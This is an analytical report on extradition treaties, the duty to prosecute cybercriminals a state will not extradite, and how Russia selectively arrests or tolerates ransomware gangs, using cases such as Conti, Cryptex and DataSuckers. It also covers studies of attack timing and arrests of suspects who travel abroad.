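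Human-rights objections are fairly new to extradition law. According to Plachta's *Contemporary Problems of Extradition*, states' interests, such as sovereignty and keeping their alliances, dominated the practice for centuries.

These refusals depended on the two men's medical conditions and gave no general protection to British hackers. In December 2012 the Director of Public Prosecutions, Keir Starmer, announced that Britain would not prosecute McKinnon either. The witnesses and most of the evidence were in the United States, the American authorities were unwilling to send all of them to London, and he thought the chance of a conviction was not high. In Love's case the High Court urged British prosecutors to pursue him at home, but there is no public record of a trial.

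So a suspect can escape trial even when both governments want one and trust each other. Some of the reasons would apply more strongly between the United States and Russia.

### What the duty to prosecute requires

Under Article 6 of the 1957 European Convention on Extradition, a state may refuse to extradite its nationals. If it refuses, it must, at the requesting state's request, submit the case to its own authorities "in order that proceedings may be taken if they are considered appropriate". The requesting state sends its files and exhibits, and the refusing state must tell it the result.

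The drafting committee considered a stronger duty to prosecute but did not adopt it. According to the Council of Europe's *European Convention on Extradition Explanatory notes* (1998), one expert, supported by two others, proposed that a state refusing extradition "shall proceed against" the suspect as if he had committed the offence on its own territory. The notes explain that a refusing state must submit the case but need not start legal proceedings.

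In many countries, prosecutors must judge whether the evidence is strong enough before they charge anyone, and a treaty that forced them to bring hopeless cases would be unfair to defendants. But a prosecutor who never intended to act can also claim that the evidence is too weak.

The Budapest Convention narrows that freedom somewhat. Under Article 24, the authorities must handle the case as they would any comparable offence under their law and report the final outcome. Article 22 also requires each party to give its courts jurisdiction over citizens whom it refuses to extradite because of their nationality.

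Article 37 of the UN Convention against Cybercrime, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, imposes a similar duty. It adds that the state must submit the case "without undue delay" and that the two countries must cooperate on evidence. A state can also satisfy the duty by surrendering a citizen for trial on condition that he returns home to serve his sentence. This option helps countries whose law permits it, but Article 61 of Russia's constitution makes no exception for conditional surrender.

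| | European Convention on Extradition | Budapest Convention | UN Convention against Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals covered | Because of nationality | Because of nationality, or because the state claims jurisdiction itself | Because of nationality |
| Standard for prosecutors | Act if they consider it appropriate | Treat the case like a comparable domestic offence | Treat the case like a comparable domestic offence |
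| Must report the outcome | Yes | Yes | Not expressly, under Article 37 |
| In force | Yes | Yes | No |
| Russia | Ratified in 1999 | Never signed | Signed, not ratified |
| United States | Not a party | Party | Not signed |

The word "comparable" leaves a loophole. If a state's police ignore hackers whose victims are foreign, its prosecutors could ignore another such case and claim to be treating it like all the others. Under the better reading, they should compare it with an attack on a domestic victim, since the duty is meant to make up for the missing extradition, but nobody can force a reluctant prosecutor to adopt that reading.

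The duty to prosecute in all three treaties also does not cover refusals on human-rights grounds. May's decision on McKinnon was not based on his nationality, so the Budapest Convention did not oblige Britain to submit his case to prosecutors. Drafters considered extending the duty in the European Convention to other kinds of refusal, but several experts thought this unnecessary because a state that learned of an offender on its territory would look into the matter anyway.

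### Who has accepted the duty

All 46 members of the Council of Europe have ratified the European Convention on Extradition, as have a few other countries, including Israel and South Korea. Russia joined the convention while it was a member of the Council, and its departure from the Council in 2022 did not automatically end its obligations under the convention. A German or French prosecutor can therefore invoke Article 6 against Russia, but an American one cannot.

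In June 2026, the Budapest Convention had 82 parties and two signatories that had not ratified it, and 13 other countries had been invited to join, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). The parties include the United States, Britain, Germany, Brazil and Ukraine. China has never joined. Russia belonged to the Council of Europe when the convention opened for signature, and Meduza notes that it was the only member never to sign.

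Russia said it objected to Article 32, which lets investigators in one member country obtain data stored in another without asking its government if the data are public or someone with lawful authority over them consents. From 2004 the Russian foreign ministry campaigned against this provision as a threat to sovereignty.

Alexander Seger, a former executive secretary of the Council of Europe's committee on the convention, rejects that explanation in Just Security, an American law and policy journal. He points out that the G8's justice and interior ministers had agreed on the same provision in Moscow in October 1999. He believes Russia stayed out because most members did not share its ideas about state control of information, and because it had little interest in effective cooperation against cybercrime.

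Seger spent years promoting the Budapest Convention, so he is not a neutral judge of a country that tried to replace it. Still, the Moscow meeting is hard to reconcile with the official explanation. The Russian government could have changed its mind about sovereignty in five years, and the 1999 agreement does not show what Russian officials privately wanted.

The UN convention, which Russia did want, is not yet in force. Russia, China and Brazil signed it the day it opened for signature in October 2025, and Germany signed in June 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. India signed in September 2026, and Ukraine was not on the database's list at the end of that month. Only Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam have ratified it so far, according to *Переговоры по протоколу к Конвенции против киберпреступности начнутся в январе* (2026), a report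 by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ.

In August 2026 Meduza reported that the Russian government planned to submit the convention to parliament by the end of the year, with reservations whose content was still unknown. According to RAPSI, Russian foreign ministry official Grigory Lukyantsev said in November that the convention was meant to eliminate the "grey zones" where international cybercrime groups hide. Talks on a protocol to add more crimes start in January 2027. Russia wants it to cover, among other things, extremism, organising mass disorder and unlawful uses of AI.

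Once the convention is in force, a member could in principle take Russia to court for ignoring it. Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* describes how a dispute could go to arbitration and then, if the states failed to organise that within six months, to the International Court of Justice. But states may opt out of this procedure, as all three that have ratified so far have done, and Russia could too.

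The 2000 UN Convention against Transnational Organized Crime, which both Russia and the United States have ratified, already contains almost the same duty as Article 37. It applies to serious crimes by organised groups, which would include many ransomware gangs. Russia has therefore already accepted a duty to prosecute in those cases, so the main difficulty lies elsewhere.

### What a home trial needs

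Under all three conventions, the duty to prosecute at home arises only when the other state requests it, normally after that state has asked for extradition and been refused. American prosecutors may not want to make this request, because they would have to tell the suspect's government what they know. If anyone there warned him, he could destroy evidence and stop travelling abroad. Keeping the indictment secret preserves the chance of arresting him in another country.

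A request can also end up blocking extradition if the suspect is a foreigner. Under Article 464, Russia may not extradite anyone if it has already closed a case against them over the same act. A half-hearted investigation that ends with the case closed could therefore bar an extradition that Russia had been free to grant.

The home court then needs evidence it can use. The foreign police may have seized a server or infiltrated a chat group, and the defence will want to question how they did it. In The Insider's *Extradite or prosecute*, Yevgeny Smirnov, a Russian human-rights lawyer, said investigators can invite foreign witnesses, ask the witnesses' own country to question them, or offer them immunity from prosecution while they visit. Complex cases, which Smirnov called "a nightmare to prosecute", also need forensic experts, whom European courts expect the defence to be able to question.

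Smirnov was commenting on a bill that would let Russia send its case files abroad so that foreign courts could try Russian emigrants. Its sponsors, all Russian MPs, cited the principle of "extradite or prosecute" and complained that other countries were refusing extradition for political reasons. Smirnov feared that Russia might use such a law to harass critics abroad. Other countries have good reason to distrust Russian files, and Russian officials can claim to distrust American ones.

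A state that hands over evidence must also trust the recipient. The files in a hacking case may reveal informants, surveillance methods or flaws in government computers, and the Americans would not send all of their material on McKinnon even to Britain. Article 40 of the UN convention lets a state refuse to supply evidence if this would harm its security or other essential interests. An American agency could reasonably invoke a rule like that to avoid giving sensitive files to Russian investigators, some of whom work for the same security services that hack American targets. Russia could then truthfully say that it had received too little evidence to bring charges.

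Finally, prosecutors have to be willing. Some governments prosecute only hackers who attack domestic victims. A treaty can require prosecutors to open a file, but they can still leave it untouched for years or ask for a light sentence. The requesting state can complain, and under the Budapest Convention it can demand to know the outcome, but it cannot appeal the decision.

Home trials work where all three conditions hold. In 1998 Israeli police arrested Ehud Tenenbaum, who had broken into American military computers. Israeli law at the time did not allow the extradition of citizens, so an Israeli court convicted and sentenced him. Prosecuting a professional gang with good lawyers would be harder, because Tenenbaum was a teenager who admitted what he had done, and the police of a friendly state wanted to help.

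### Whether joining the Budapest Convention reduced attacks

There is some statistical evidence that legal cooperation discourages attacks. *Cybercrime deterrence and international legislation* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2017) studied denial-of-service attacks, which flood a computer with traffic until it stops responding. Its data cover 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008, and include only attacks that used randomly forged return addresses.

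Researchers can detect this kind of attack from a distance. The victim's computer replies to the forged addresses, and some of the replies reach unused parts of the internet that researchers monitor. These replies reveal the victim's location but not the attacker's.

Hui and colleagues compared attacks in countries that did and did not enforce the Budapest Convention. Because a country may pass its own hacking law around the time it joins, they also collected the dates of domestic laws from four international databases. According to their appendices, 37 of the 106 countries neither ratified the convention nor passed a relevant law during the study period, and 46 passed a law without ratifying, which leaves 23 that ratified.

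They estimated that enforcing the convention reduced attacks by at least 11.8%. They found no similar effect in countries that had joined with a reservation limiting international cooperation. For example, the treaty permits a reservation that lets a state refuse to preserve data for a foreign investigation when the conduct is not a crime under its own law.

This second finding suggests that attackers cared whether police could trace them across borders. If having a cybercrime law were enough to deter them, a reservation about helping other countries should make little difference. However, only some of the 23 countries can have made such a reservation, so a few unusual ones could have influenced the result.

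Some of the attacks moved to countries that had not signed, according to HKUST (2017), the Hong Kong university where Hui works. If half of the 118 attacks in the example moved to non-members, the worldwide total would fall by only 59. Displacement can also exaggerate the measured benefit, because it raises the number of attacks in the non-members used for comparison. Hui and colleagues tested for displacement, but it is hard to separate completely from a real reduction in attacks.

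*Cyber Attacks* (Wang and Kim, 2009), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, used data on 62 countries from 2003 to 2007 and estimated that joining the convention reduced attacks originating in a country by between 16% and 25%. This measure is more relevant to havens, though the attackers may have been using hijacked machines abroad.

Hui and colleagues collected posts from a hacker forum to show that hackers think about the law. One poster wrote that investigators can't get the records if someone connects through a country that does not cooperate with the victim's country. Others asked which countries had the weakest laws, or thought the police would never bother with a foreign victim. The posts make the explanation plausible, but most date from after 2008, and many seem to come from beginners rather than professional criminals.

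The study also has limits that better statistics would not remove. Countries choose when to join, and a government that ratifies a cybercrime treaty may be hiring more detectives at the same time. Flooding a website is fairly cheap, and a modest increase in risk may put off someone who does it for fun. But a ransomware gang that expects millions of dollars, and whose own government will not arrest it, has much less reason to stop. Since Russia never joined, the data cannot show what would have happened if it had.

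### Whether the bar or the missing trial makes the haven

Let *s* be the chance that a state surrenders a suspect living there, and *t* the chance that it tries him if it does not surrender him. Then

chance of surrender or trial = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *t*

A nationality bar sets *s*, the chance of extradition, to zero for citizens, so their chance of facing trial depends only on *t*, the chance of prosecution at home. If a state with such a bar tries 70% of these suspects, nobody would call it a haven, but another state with the same bar might try only 2%. These figures are invented, but they show why Germany and Russia can have similar rules and such different reputations.

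Suppose the second state abolishes its bar on extraditing citizens. Its officials could then extradite them, but they are the same officials who were unwilling to prosecute them. If they extradite 3%, the chance rises from 2% to about 5%. Persuading the officials to hold trials would achieve far more and would not require a new constitution.

Russia's conduct also suggests that the bar on extraditing citizens is not the main cause. It has tried members of the REvil ransomware gang, so its courts can handle such cases. Its Constitution did not prevent it from extraditing foreign soldiers, but it passed a law against doing so. It has ratified at least two treaties that oblige it to consider prosecuting citizens it will not extradite.

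A bar on extraditing citizens still matters because it rules out a trial abroad when a sincere attempt to prosecute at home fails. Ukrainian prosecutors might want to punish a hacker but lack enough admissible evidence, while an American court could get evidence from the victims and the servers. Without the bar, Ukraine could send him there for trial. Criminals also know in advance that the bar protects them from extradition as long as they stay at home, and an unwilling government can cite it as a lawful reason to refuse without admitting that it would have refused anyway.

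## Why some states tolerate criminals who avoid domestic targets

Russian police regularly arrest hackers who steal from Russians but seldom arrest those who steal only from foreigners. Many criminals in the region therefore avoid victims in Russia and its neighbours. The criminals' own rules, their leaked messages and the pattern of arrests are evidence for an unspoken agreement with the authorities, though nobody has produced a written one.

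### How criminals spare local victims

The CIS exclusion is the practice of not attacking targets in Russia and the rest of the Commonwealth of Independent States, an association of former Soviet republics. Rodeheffer calls it the "golden rule" of the region's criminals. Russian-language crime forums include it in their terms of use, and malware sellers repeat it in their advertisements.

Some malware applies the rule automatically by checking which languages a computer has installed and stopping if it finds one on its list, as the first version of Conficker did. *Assessing the Political Motivations Behind Ransomware Attacks* (Nershi and Grossman, 2022) reproduces a list from one strain. It has 17 entries, including Russian, Kazakh and Armenian, but also Georgian and Syrian Arabic. Georgia left the CIS in 2009 and Syria never belonged to it, so the malware's developers may have been thinking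 of Russia's wider sphere of influence.

Ransomware gangs also put the exclusion in their contracts. Many gangs rent their software to "affiliates", who break into companies and share the ransom with them. *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025), a report by the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, counted at least 21 new affiliate programmes open to applicants between May 2024 and September 2025. It found that operators now forbid attacks on the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies that includes Russia, China, India and Brazil, as well as the CIS. Recorded Future thinks the gangs want to avoid upsetting governments friendly to Russia because they might then lose their protection at home.

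The BRICS rule can't be very effective, though. By Recorded Future's own count, India was the seventh most attacked country in 2024, with 100 victims listed on ransomware gangs' websites. Many gangs may have no such rule, or their affiliates may ignore it.

Criminals also sometimes break the older rule against attacking domestic targets. The Lurk gang infected tens of thousands of Russian devices and stole 3 billion roubles (about $32 million), according to Rodeheffer. Russia arrested the gang's members in 2016 and imprisoned 21 of them in 2022.

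### What officials get in return

DFRLab's *Take the Bribe but Watch Your Back*, by Justin Sherman of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes an unspoken "social contract." Under it, hackers should focus on foreign targets, avoid undermining the Kremlin's foreign policy, and help when the government asks.

One benefit to Russia is money. Sherman cites an estimate that hackers linked to Russia received 74% of the world's ransomware revenue in 2021. But even the total paid by victims worldwide, about $1.25 billion in 2023, is less than 0.1% of Russia's annual output. The money probably matters much more to officials who take a share of it than to the national economy.

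The security services also gain recruits. Russian authorities arrested the hacker Dmitry Dokuchaev in the 2000s. He began cooperating and eventually became an officer in the FSB, Russia's main domestic security service. But recruits have no guarantee of safety, and a Russian court convicted Dokuchaev of treason in 2019.

Some hackers work for intelligence services without joining them. American prosecutors allege that two FSB officers recruited Alexsey Belan to break into Yahoo in 2014. Belan had fled to Russia after a European country arrested him on American charges. According to the indictment, the FSB gave him information about the American case against him and let him profit from the Yahoo break-in. He may have been easier to recruit because he needed somewhere to live where the police would not arrest him.

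The best evidence of what a ransomware gang can offer the state comes from the internal messages of Conti. A Ukrainian leaked more than 60,000 of them after the gang's leaders declared support for Russia's invasion in February 2022. Conti had between 65 and 100 members, paid its programmers $1,000 to $2,500 a month, and took in an estimated $180 million in 2021. Most of the messages concern ordinary business, such as salaries and ransom negotiations.

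Nershi and Grossman describe an exchange in which a manager called "Mango" told Conti's leader, "Stern", that the FSB wanted material from Bellingcat, a group of journalists that had investigated the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The two men agreed to help because they were "patriots", and later handed over stolen documents.

Stern also had a government source, who told him that Russian police had reopened a case against Conti at the request of the United States but would not investigate it seriously. The source advised him to keep a low profile for at least ten days. This is unusually direct evidence that the police were unwilling to act, because they knew about the gang and had received a foreign request. But it relies on the source's word, and a corrupt official has an incentive to exaggerate the protection he can provide.

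### When prosecution is worthwhile

A government's choice can be written as a comparison. It should prosecute when

domestic harm + foreign pressure > usefulness + cost of enforcement

"Usefulness" includes bribes, information and skilled labour. The cost of enforcement includes detectives' time and the risk of antagonising a powerful patron.

Suppose foreign governments press Russia to prosecute a ransomware gang and a money-laundering exchange, and Russia prosecutes only when foreign pressure plus domestic harm outweighs the burden of prosecution plus the target's value to its security services. On an invented scale, the pressure is 4 points in each case, the domestic harm is 1 and the burden is 2. The gang passes information to the security services and is worth 7 points to them, while the exchange is worth 1. Russia would prosecute the exchange (5 points for, 3 against) and leave the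 gang alone (5 for, 9 against). If the gang robbed a large Russian bank and its domestic harm rose to 8, Russia would prosecute it too (12 for, 9 against).

Criminals have little control over foreign pressure, but they can keep domestic harm close to zero, which helps explain why they take the CIS exclusion seriously.

However, this comparison can easily explain any outcome after the fact. One can say that a criminal Russia arrests had stopped being useful and that one it leaves alone must be valuable. A fair test needs evidence of usefulness from a source other than the arrest record, such as Conti's messages. The comparison also treats the state as a single decision-maker, although an officer who takes a bribe does not bear the diplomatic consequences of protecting the person who paid it.

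### The Dark Covenant reports

Recorded Future has published three reports on how Russian criminals and officials deal with each other. The original, Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant*, came out in September 2021 and divided their links into three kinds. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 2.0*, from January 2023, gave these definitions and examples:

| Link | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | A precise connection between a state institution and a criminal | The FSB's recruitment of Dokuchaev |
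| Indirect | Clear signs that the state uses criminals' resources or staff, without a proven connection | Probable spying through GameOver Zeus, a criminal botnet |
| Tacit | Crimes whose targets or timing suit the state, which looks the other way | No named case |

Rodeheffer cites a 2015 conference talk by researchers who had found GameOver Zeus commands to search infected computers for material about Georgian and Ukrainian intelligence. Such material would have been of little use to a bank thief.

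Tacit agreement is much harder to establish. One could argue that almost any attack on a large Western company suits the Russian government, and its failure to punish the attacker could have other causes. In 2021 Recorded Future treated a lack of punishment as a sign of tolerance or approval. In 2023 it judged that Russia's seizures of criminal websites before the invasion of Ukraine were probably meant to hide cooperation with criminals. If both enforcement and its absence count as evidence of collusion, it is hard to see what Russian action would count against the theory.

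Recorded Future claimed in an October 2025 report that Russia had moved from "passive tolerance to active management" of cybercriminals since 2023. It said officials now choose whom to arrest, stage some arrests for publicity, and use criminals as bargaining chips, including in prisoner swaps. It expected Russia to keep arresting people who provide money laundering and hosting services while protecting hackers who are useful to the intelligence agencies.

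Arrests have probably increased, but it is less clear that the policy changed, because Russia was already jailing some hackers and recruiting others long before 2023. The report also concentrates on people whom Western police targeted in Operation Endgame, a campaign against ransomware suppliers that began in May 2024. This focus will tend to make foreign pressure seem important, because most of the cases involve it.

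Recorded Future, a security vendor, draws these inferences from leaked chats, forum posts and public announcements. It has no access to the Russian government's deliberations, and it describes the events it lists as indicators rather than proof. Criminals on forums may also boast about official contacts they don't have. The Conti leaks are stronger evidence because the group's members were writing to colleagues and did not expect outsiders to read the messages.

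### Cryptex and the leaders of Conti

Recorded Future's main evidence for selective protection is a contrast between two cases. In September 2024, American and European authorities seized infrastructure belonging to Cryptex, a cryptocurrency exchange, and two related payment services. The United States imposed sanctions on Cryptex and its operator, Sergey Ivanov, and alleged that the services had laundered more than $1 billion.

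About a week later, Russia's Investigative Committee, which handles serious crimes, announced mass arrests. Cimpanu (2024), in *Russia arrests Cryptex founder a week after US sanctions*, put the number at 96 and reported that the case covered 33 other illegal payment systems. Investigators seized about $16 million in roubles. Ivanov was still in pre-trial detention that December.

Conti's leaders have fared much better. Conti grew out of Trickbot, a gang named after its malware, and the two shared many members. In May 2025 German police publicly identified the person known as Stern as Vitalii Kovalev and placed him and three other alleged Trickbot members on the European Union's most-wanted list. By September, Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against any of the four.

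Russian media reported in July 2024 that police had arrested Fyodor Andreev, a lower-ranking member whom Germany had listed as wanted two months earlier. Another lower-ranking member told an associate that September that he had just been released from custody. Recorded Future interprets these episodes as harassment that keeps the gang under control without destroying it. Short detentions could equally mean that detectives lacked evidence or that someone paid for a release.

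Conti and Cryptex both drew heavy foreign pressure, but Conti had supplied information to the FSB, and nothing public suggests that Cryptex had. One week is too short to prepare nearly a hundred arrests, so Russian investigators must have already been watching the exchange. Recorded Future concludes that they were holding the case until foreign pressure made it useful.

A simpler explanation is that Russia may have wanted to close unlicensed exchanges for its own reasons, and investigators may have moved quickly once the American announcement gave suspects a reason to flee. A later case makes this more plausible. In August 2026, the FSB and the Interior Ministry arrested more than 20 people at exchanges in Moscow's financial district, according to The Moscow Times' *FSB Raids Moscow City Crypto Exchanges Accused of Laundering Stolen Cash* (2026). The FSB accused them of laundering money that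 telephone fraudsters in Ukraine had stolen from Russians, so Russia had a domestic reason to act without a foreign complaint.

### An officer who sold protection

Grigory Tsaregorodtsev ran an FSB counterintelligence department in Perm, a city near the Urals. In 2016 he discovered a group of local hackers selling stolen payment card data and asked them for a bribe. They paid him $1.7 million for protection from prosecution.

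The protection failed in February 2022, when the Interior Ministry's computer crime unit arrested six of the hackers. They told investigators about Tsaregorodtsev, who by then had expensive cars, property and 100 gold bars. In April 2024 a court sentenced him to nine years in prison and fined him 320 million roubles, about $3.5 million.

Tsaregorodtsev's lawyers argued that he was guilty of fraud, not bribery, because he had taken money for protection he did not deliver. Sherman thinks this argument shows how normal such payments are, but the lawyers may only have wanted a lesser charge. Sherman also suggests that the FSB chose not to protect him in order to preserve its reputation among criminals, who would stop paying if officers could take their money and abandon them. But the FSB may simply have been unable to save him because another agency had good evidence against him.

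The original arrests are harder to explain, because the hackers' websites sold data stolen from Americans. The United States had contacted Russian police about the scheme. Russia may also have had a domestic reason, since some of the customers were Russians who wanted to hide purchases from financial regulators. Sherman acknowledges that nobody outside the investigation knows which reason mattered.

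Tsaregorodtsev seems to have been selling protection for personal gain, with no known benefit to Russian foreign policy. Maksim Yakubets, the alleged leader of a gang called Evil Corp, had a much better connection in his father-in-law, Eduard Benderskiy, a former FSB special forces officer. American and British authorities have publicly tied Benderskiy to the gang, Dobrynin reported for Radio Free Europe in *SAD i UK javno povezuju bivšeg FSB-ovca s ruskim hakerima*. The US Treasury says Yakubets also worked for the FSB, so his family influence is hard to separate from his usefulness to the state.

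### Arrests in 2025 and 2026

Several recent cases are a better test of whether domestic harm leads a state to act. In April 2025 Russia arrested two executives of Aeza, a hosting company popular with criminals, and accused them of hosting BlackSprut, an online drug market that had advertised on billboards in Moscow. Aeza had also hosted part of a pro-Kremlin disinformation campaign, but even if that was useful to the state, it did not prevent the arrests. The United States did not sanction Aeza until July, so the sanctions cannot have caused the arrests.

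In October 2025, Russia arrested three people accused of creating Meduza Stealer, a program that steals passwords and other data. Risky Business' *Russia arrests Meduza Stealer group* reported that someone had used the program against a government network in Astrakhan, in southern Russia. The suspects faced up to five years in prison.

A year later, Moscow police detained three suspected members of DataSuckers, a group that had attacked companies in both Russia and Ukraine. Antoniuk (2026), in *Moscow police detain suspected DataSuckers hackers*, connects the arrests with a data breach at Dodo Pizza, a large Russian chain, which exposed records of hundreds of millions of orders. Police reportedly found one suspect, a 19-year-old, because he accidentally revealed his internet address. In November 2026, the Russian newspaper *Vedomosti* reported that police had broken up another group, "Vasya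 Grek", which sent fraudulent emails to Russian and foreign companies.

Foreign pressure may have mattered more in the case of LeakBase, a forum for stolen data with over 142,000 members. The FBI and police in 14 other countries took it down in March 2026, and Russia arrested the suspected owner, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Russia Owner of LeakBase Arrested*.

| Case | Harm in Russia | Foreign pressure before arrest | Known use to the state | Russian response |
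|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lurk | High | None reported | One member claimed to have hacked for the FSB | Prison for 21 people |
| Perm card sellers | Unclear | American request | Bribes to one officer | Six arrests |
| Cryptex | Unclear | Sanctions and seizures | None reported | 96 arrests |
| Conti and Trickbot leaders | Low | Most-wanted listings | Information for the FSB | None seen by September 2025 |
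| Aeza | High | None reported | Hosting for disinformation | Two arrests |
| Meduza Stealer | High | None reported | None reported | Three arrests |
| DataSuckers | High | None reported | None reported | Three arrests |
| LeakBase | Unclear | Takedown by 15 countries | None reported | One arrest |

Russia acted against suspects in every case where the harm at home was clear, even when they had apparently done something for the state. Where domestic harm was low or unclear, it acted only after foreign pressure, and it still did not act against Conti's leaders. This is what we would expect from the comparison.

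But most of these cases became news because of the arrests, so the sample leaves out gangs that attacked Russians and were not arrested. The lack of reported informants is also weak evidence, because the FSB does not disclose who its informants are.

At least one case is harder to explain this way. In December 2024 Russia arrested Mikhail Matveev, an alleged ransomware hacker whom American prosecutors had indicted 19 months earlier. Rodeheffer suggests that Matveev had attracted too much attention by giving interviews. Publicity could count as a harm to the state, but adding a new harm for each awkward case would make the explanation impossible to disprove.

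Sentencing seems to follow a similar pattern. Recorded Future notes that members of the REvil gang and the hackers of RBS WorldPay, an American payment processor, received suspended sentences in Russia, while a man who had disrupted Russian infrastructure got 16 years in a high-security penal colony, according to *Russia jailed hacker who worked for Ukrainian intelligence* (2025). But prosecutors had charged him with treason, so the five-year maximum in the Meduza Stealer case is probably a better guide to what an ordinary hacker risks by attacking Russians.

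### Ransomware before elections

If the Russian government influenced whom ransomware gangs attacked, the effect might show up in the timing of the attacks. Nershi and Grossman, then at Stanford University, tested this with data from the websites where gangs name their victims. The data covered 4,194 victims in 102 countries between May 2019 and May 2022. Eight of the 55 gangs were based in Russia, and they accounted for 1,910 of the victims.

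The researchers then counted daily attacks in the six countries with the most victims: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Italy. Five of these countries held a national election during the period studied. Russia-based gangs made about 0.27 more attacks per day in the month before an election than at other times, and about 0.42 more per day in the three months before. The increase for other gangs was not statistically significant.

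Nershi and Grossman's model predicts the number of attacks, so 0.27 means roughly one extra attack every four days, although they describe these figures as percentage increases in the chance of an attack. When they instead measured whether a country suffered any attack on a given day, the chance rose by 7 to 10 percentage points.

The contrast between Russian and other gangs is weaker than it looks. In the final month, the estimated increase for other gangs was 0.21 attacks per day, nearly as large as the Russian figure but much less precise. Over three months the gap is wider, at 0.42 for Russian gangs and 0.17 for others. But if the two estimates are treated as independent, the gap is only roughly 1.3 times its standard error, and researchers usually look for about twice.

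Most of the estimated effect of the presidential election probably comes from the United States. An extra 0.42 attacks a day for three months would be about 38 attacks, yet Russia-based gangs hit only about 63 Italian victims in the entire three years, compared with more than 1,100 American ones. The model adjusts for busy months by adding the same number of attacks to every country. If Russia-based gangs were simply busier in autumn 2020, the United States would have suffered far more additional attacks than Italy, and that difference could appear in the model as an effect of the election.

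Even if the increase is real, the Kremlin may not have ordered it. Attacks on government bodies rose only slightly before elections, and attacks on media, finance, energy and utilities fell. Most of the rise was in other sectors. The researchers therefore favour a "spillover" explanation, in which hackers who break into computers for the state before an election reuse the same methods to make money. This would imply close ties between hackers and the state, but one would also expect a rise in attacks on ordinary companies from gangs that only wanted money.

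Stanford's *New Paper*, which summarises a later version of the study, adds that companies that left Russia after the invasion of Ukraine were more likely to suffer ransomware attacks in the following months. Ransomware attacks overall declined after the invasion, perhaps because Russia had enlisted some of the hackers for the war. *Financial Incentives May Explain the Perceived Lack of Ransomware*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues instead that the gangs mostly stayed out of the war for financial reasons. The study is at best modest evidence that politics affects the gangs. Conti's messages are more informative about how it affects them.

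### Policy, corruption or weak police

Corruption alone might lead Russia to shelter hackers who avoid targets in the Commonwealth of Independent States, even if nobody in the Kremlin had decided to do so. An officer who takes bribes can protect a hacker only as long as nobody powerful complains, and a Moscow bank has access to ministers that a hospital in Ohio lacks. Officers would therefore sell protection mainly to hackers with foreign victims, and hackers would learn to avoid Russian targets.

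Corruption of this kind also occurs outside Russia. In December 2025, Georgia arrested its former security chief over alleged bribes from fraudulent call centres (Cimpanu, 2025, *Georgia arrests ex-security chief over bribes from scam call centers*).

Rivalry between agencies could also explain why protection is uneven. The Interior Ministry's police, not the FSB, arrested the Perm hackers, and the Investigative Committee arrested the people behind Cryptex. Some Conti members thought that the intelligence services were neutral or sympathetic towards ransomware, but that the police were on the Americans' side. A gang's safety may therefore depend on which agency finds it first and whether its patron can overrule the other agencies.

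Weak police capacity is a poor explanation for Russia's tolerance of these criminals today, since the police who traced the DataSuckers suspects could presumably trace some ransomware hackers too. Limited resources may still explain part of the pattern, because police everywhere prioritize victims who file complaints at their own stations, and Russian detectives have a lot of telephone fraud to handle. But a lack of staff would not explain why a government source assured Stern that an open case would go nowhere.

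Even a country at war can pursue such cases. In November 2026, Ukrainian police announced that they had searched 66 locations with the FBI's help and arrested four suspected members of a ransomware gang (Faisal, 2026, *Ukraine and FBI Arrest Four Ransomware Suspects Who Posed as IT Support*). The gang had extorted more than $40.5 million from at least 28 companies around the world. Ukraine has a strong reason to help because it depends on Western support.

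Ukraine has much less reason to protect Russians than its own citizens. Rodeheffer estimates that tens of thousands of people in Ukraine work in scams aimed at Russian citizens, and reports that police cooperation between the two countries effectively ended after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Ukraine may therefore be something of a haven for people who defraud Russians, although this does not show that its government approves of them.

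The FSB's request to Conti and the recruitment of Belan are difficult to explain as bribery alone, because the services wanted information as well as money. Corruption and indifference may be enough to explain why the many gangs with no known intelligence work are tolerated. If the Kremlin has a policy of tolerance, foreign governments could see arrests fairly quickly by persuading it to change that policy. But if local officers are selling protection, an order from Moscow might only lead them to charge more for it.

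### When the state employs the hackers

North Korea does not need a bargain with independent criminals because its government employs hackers to steal. Nershi and Grossman cite the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank by hackers who had tried to take nearly $1 billion. They also cite an estimate that North Korea had obtained at least $1.75 billion through hacking by 2021. SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, reports evidence that the North Korean government also runs or manages ransomware operations.

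Russia also has state hackers. According to Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, the group NoName presents itself as independent activists but is a covert project of an organisation Vladimir Putin established in 2018. The organisation's employees paid for NoName's servers and chose its targets. Conti, by comparison, chose nearly all its victims itself and kept the ransoms.

To arrest its hackers, North Korea would have to punish its own staff for following orders and give up the income they bring in. Other countries can still act against the parts of an operation that are outside North Korea. *DataSuckers suspects arrested in Russia* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the United States disrupted 40 North Korean "laptop farms", which are collections of computers, usually kept in American homes, that let North Koreans pose as remote workers living in the United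 States.

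## Arresting suspects when they travel

A nationality bar protects a Russian hacker only while he is in Russia. If he flies to Cyprus or Thailand, the local authorities can extradite him as they would any other foreigner. American prosecutors have relied on this for more than a decade. They charge a suspect in secret, wait for him to travel, and ask the country he visits to arrest and extradite him.

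### How an arrest abroad works

An American grand jury can indict someone under seal, which means that the court keeps the charges secret. The suspect then has no particular reason to avoid travelling. Prosecutors unsealed the charges against Evgenii Ptitsyn, a Russian whom they accuse of running the Phobos ransomware operation, only after South Korea had extradited him, according to the US Department of Justice's *Phobos Ransomware Administrator Extradited From South Korea To Face Cybercrime Charges*.

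Police in other countries also need to know that a suspect is wanted, and an Interpol red notice can alert them. Krebs on Security (2014) cited a Russian television report that Aleksandr Panin, the creator of the bank-theft program SpyEye, was high on Interpol's wanted list when he turned up in the Dominican Republic. But Russia belongs to Interpol too, and word of a notice that its police can read might reach the suspect. A direct tip to the country he is visiting avoids that problem. Thai police said an FBI tip about a travelling "world-class hacker" led them to arrest a Russian on the island of Phuket in November 2025, according to Kansas Public Radio's *Russian hacking suspect wanted by the FBI arrested on Thai resort island* (2025).

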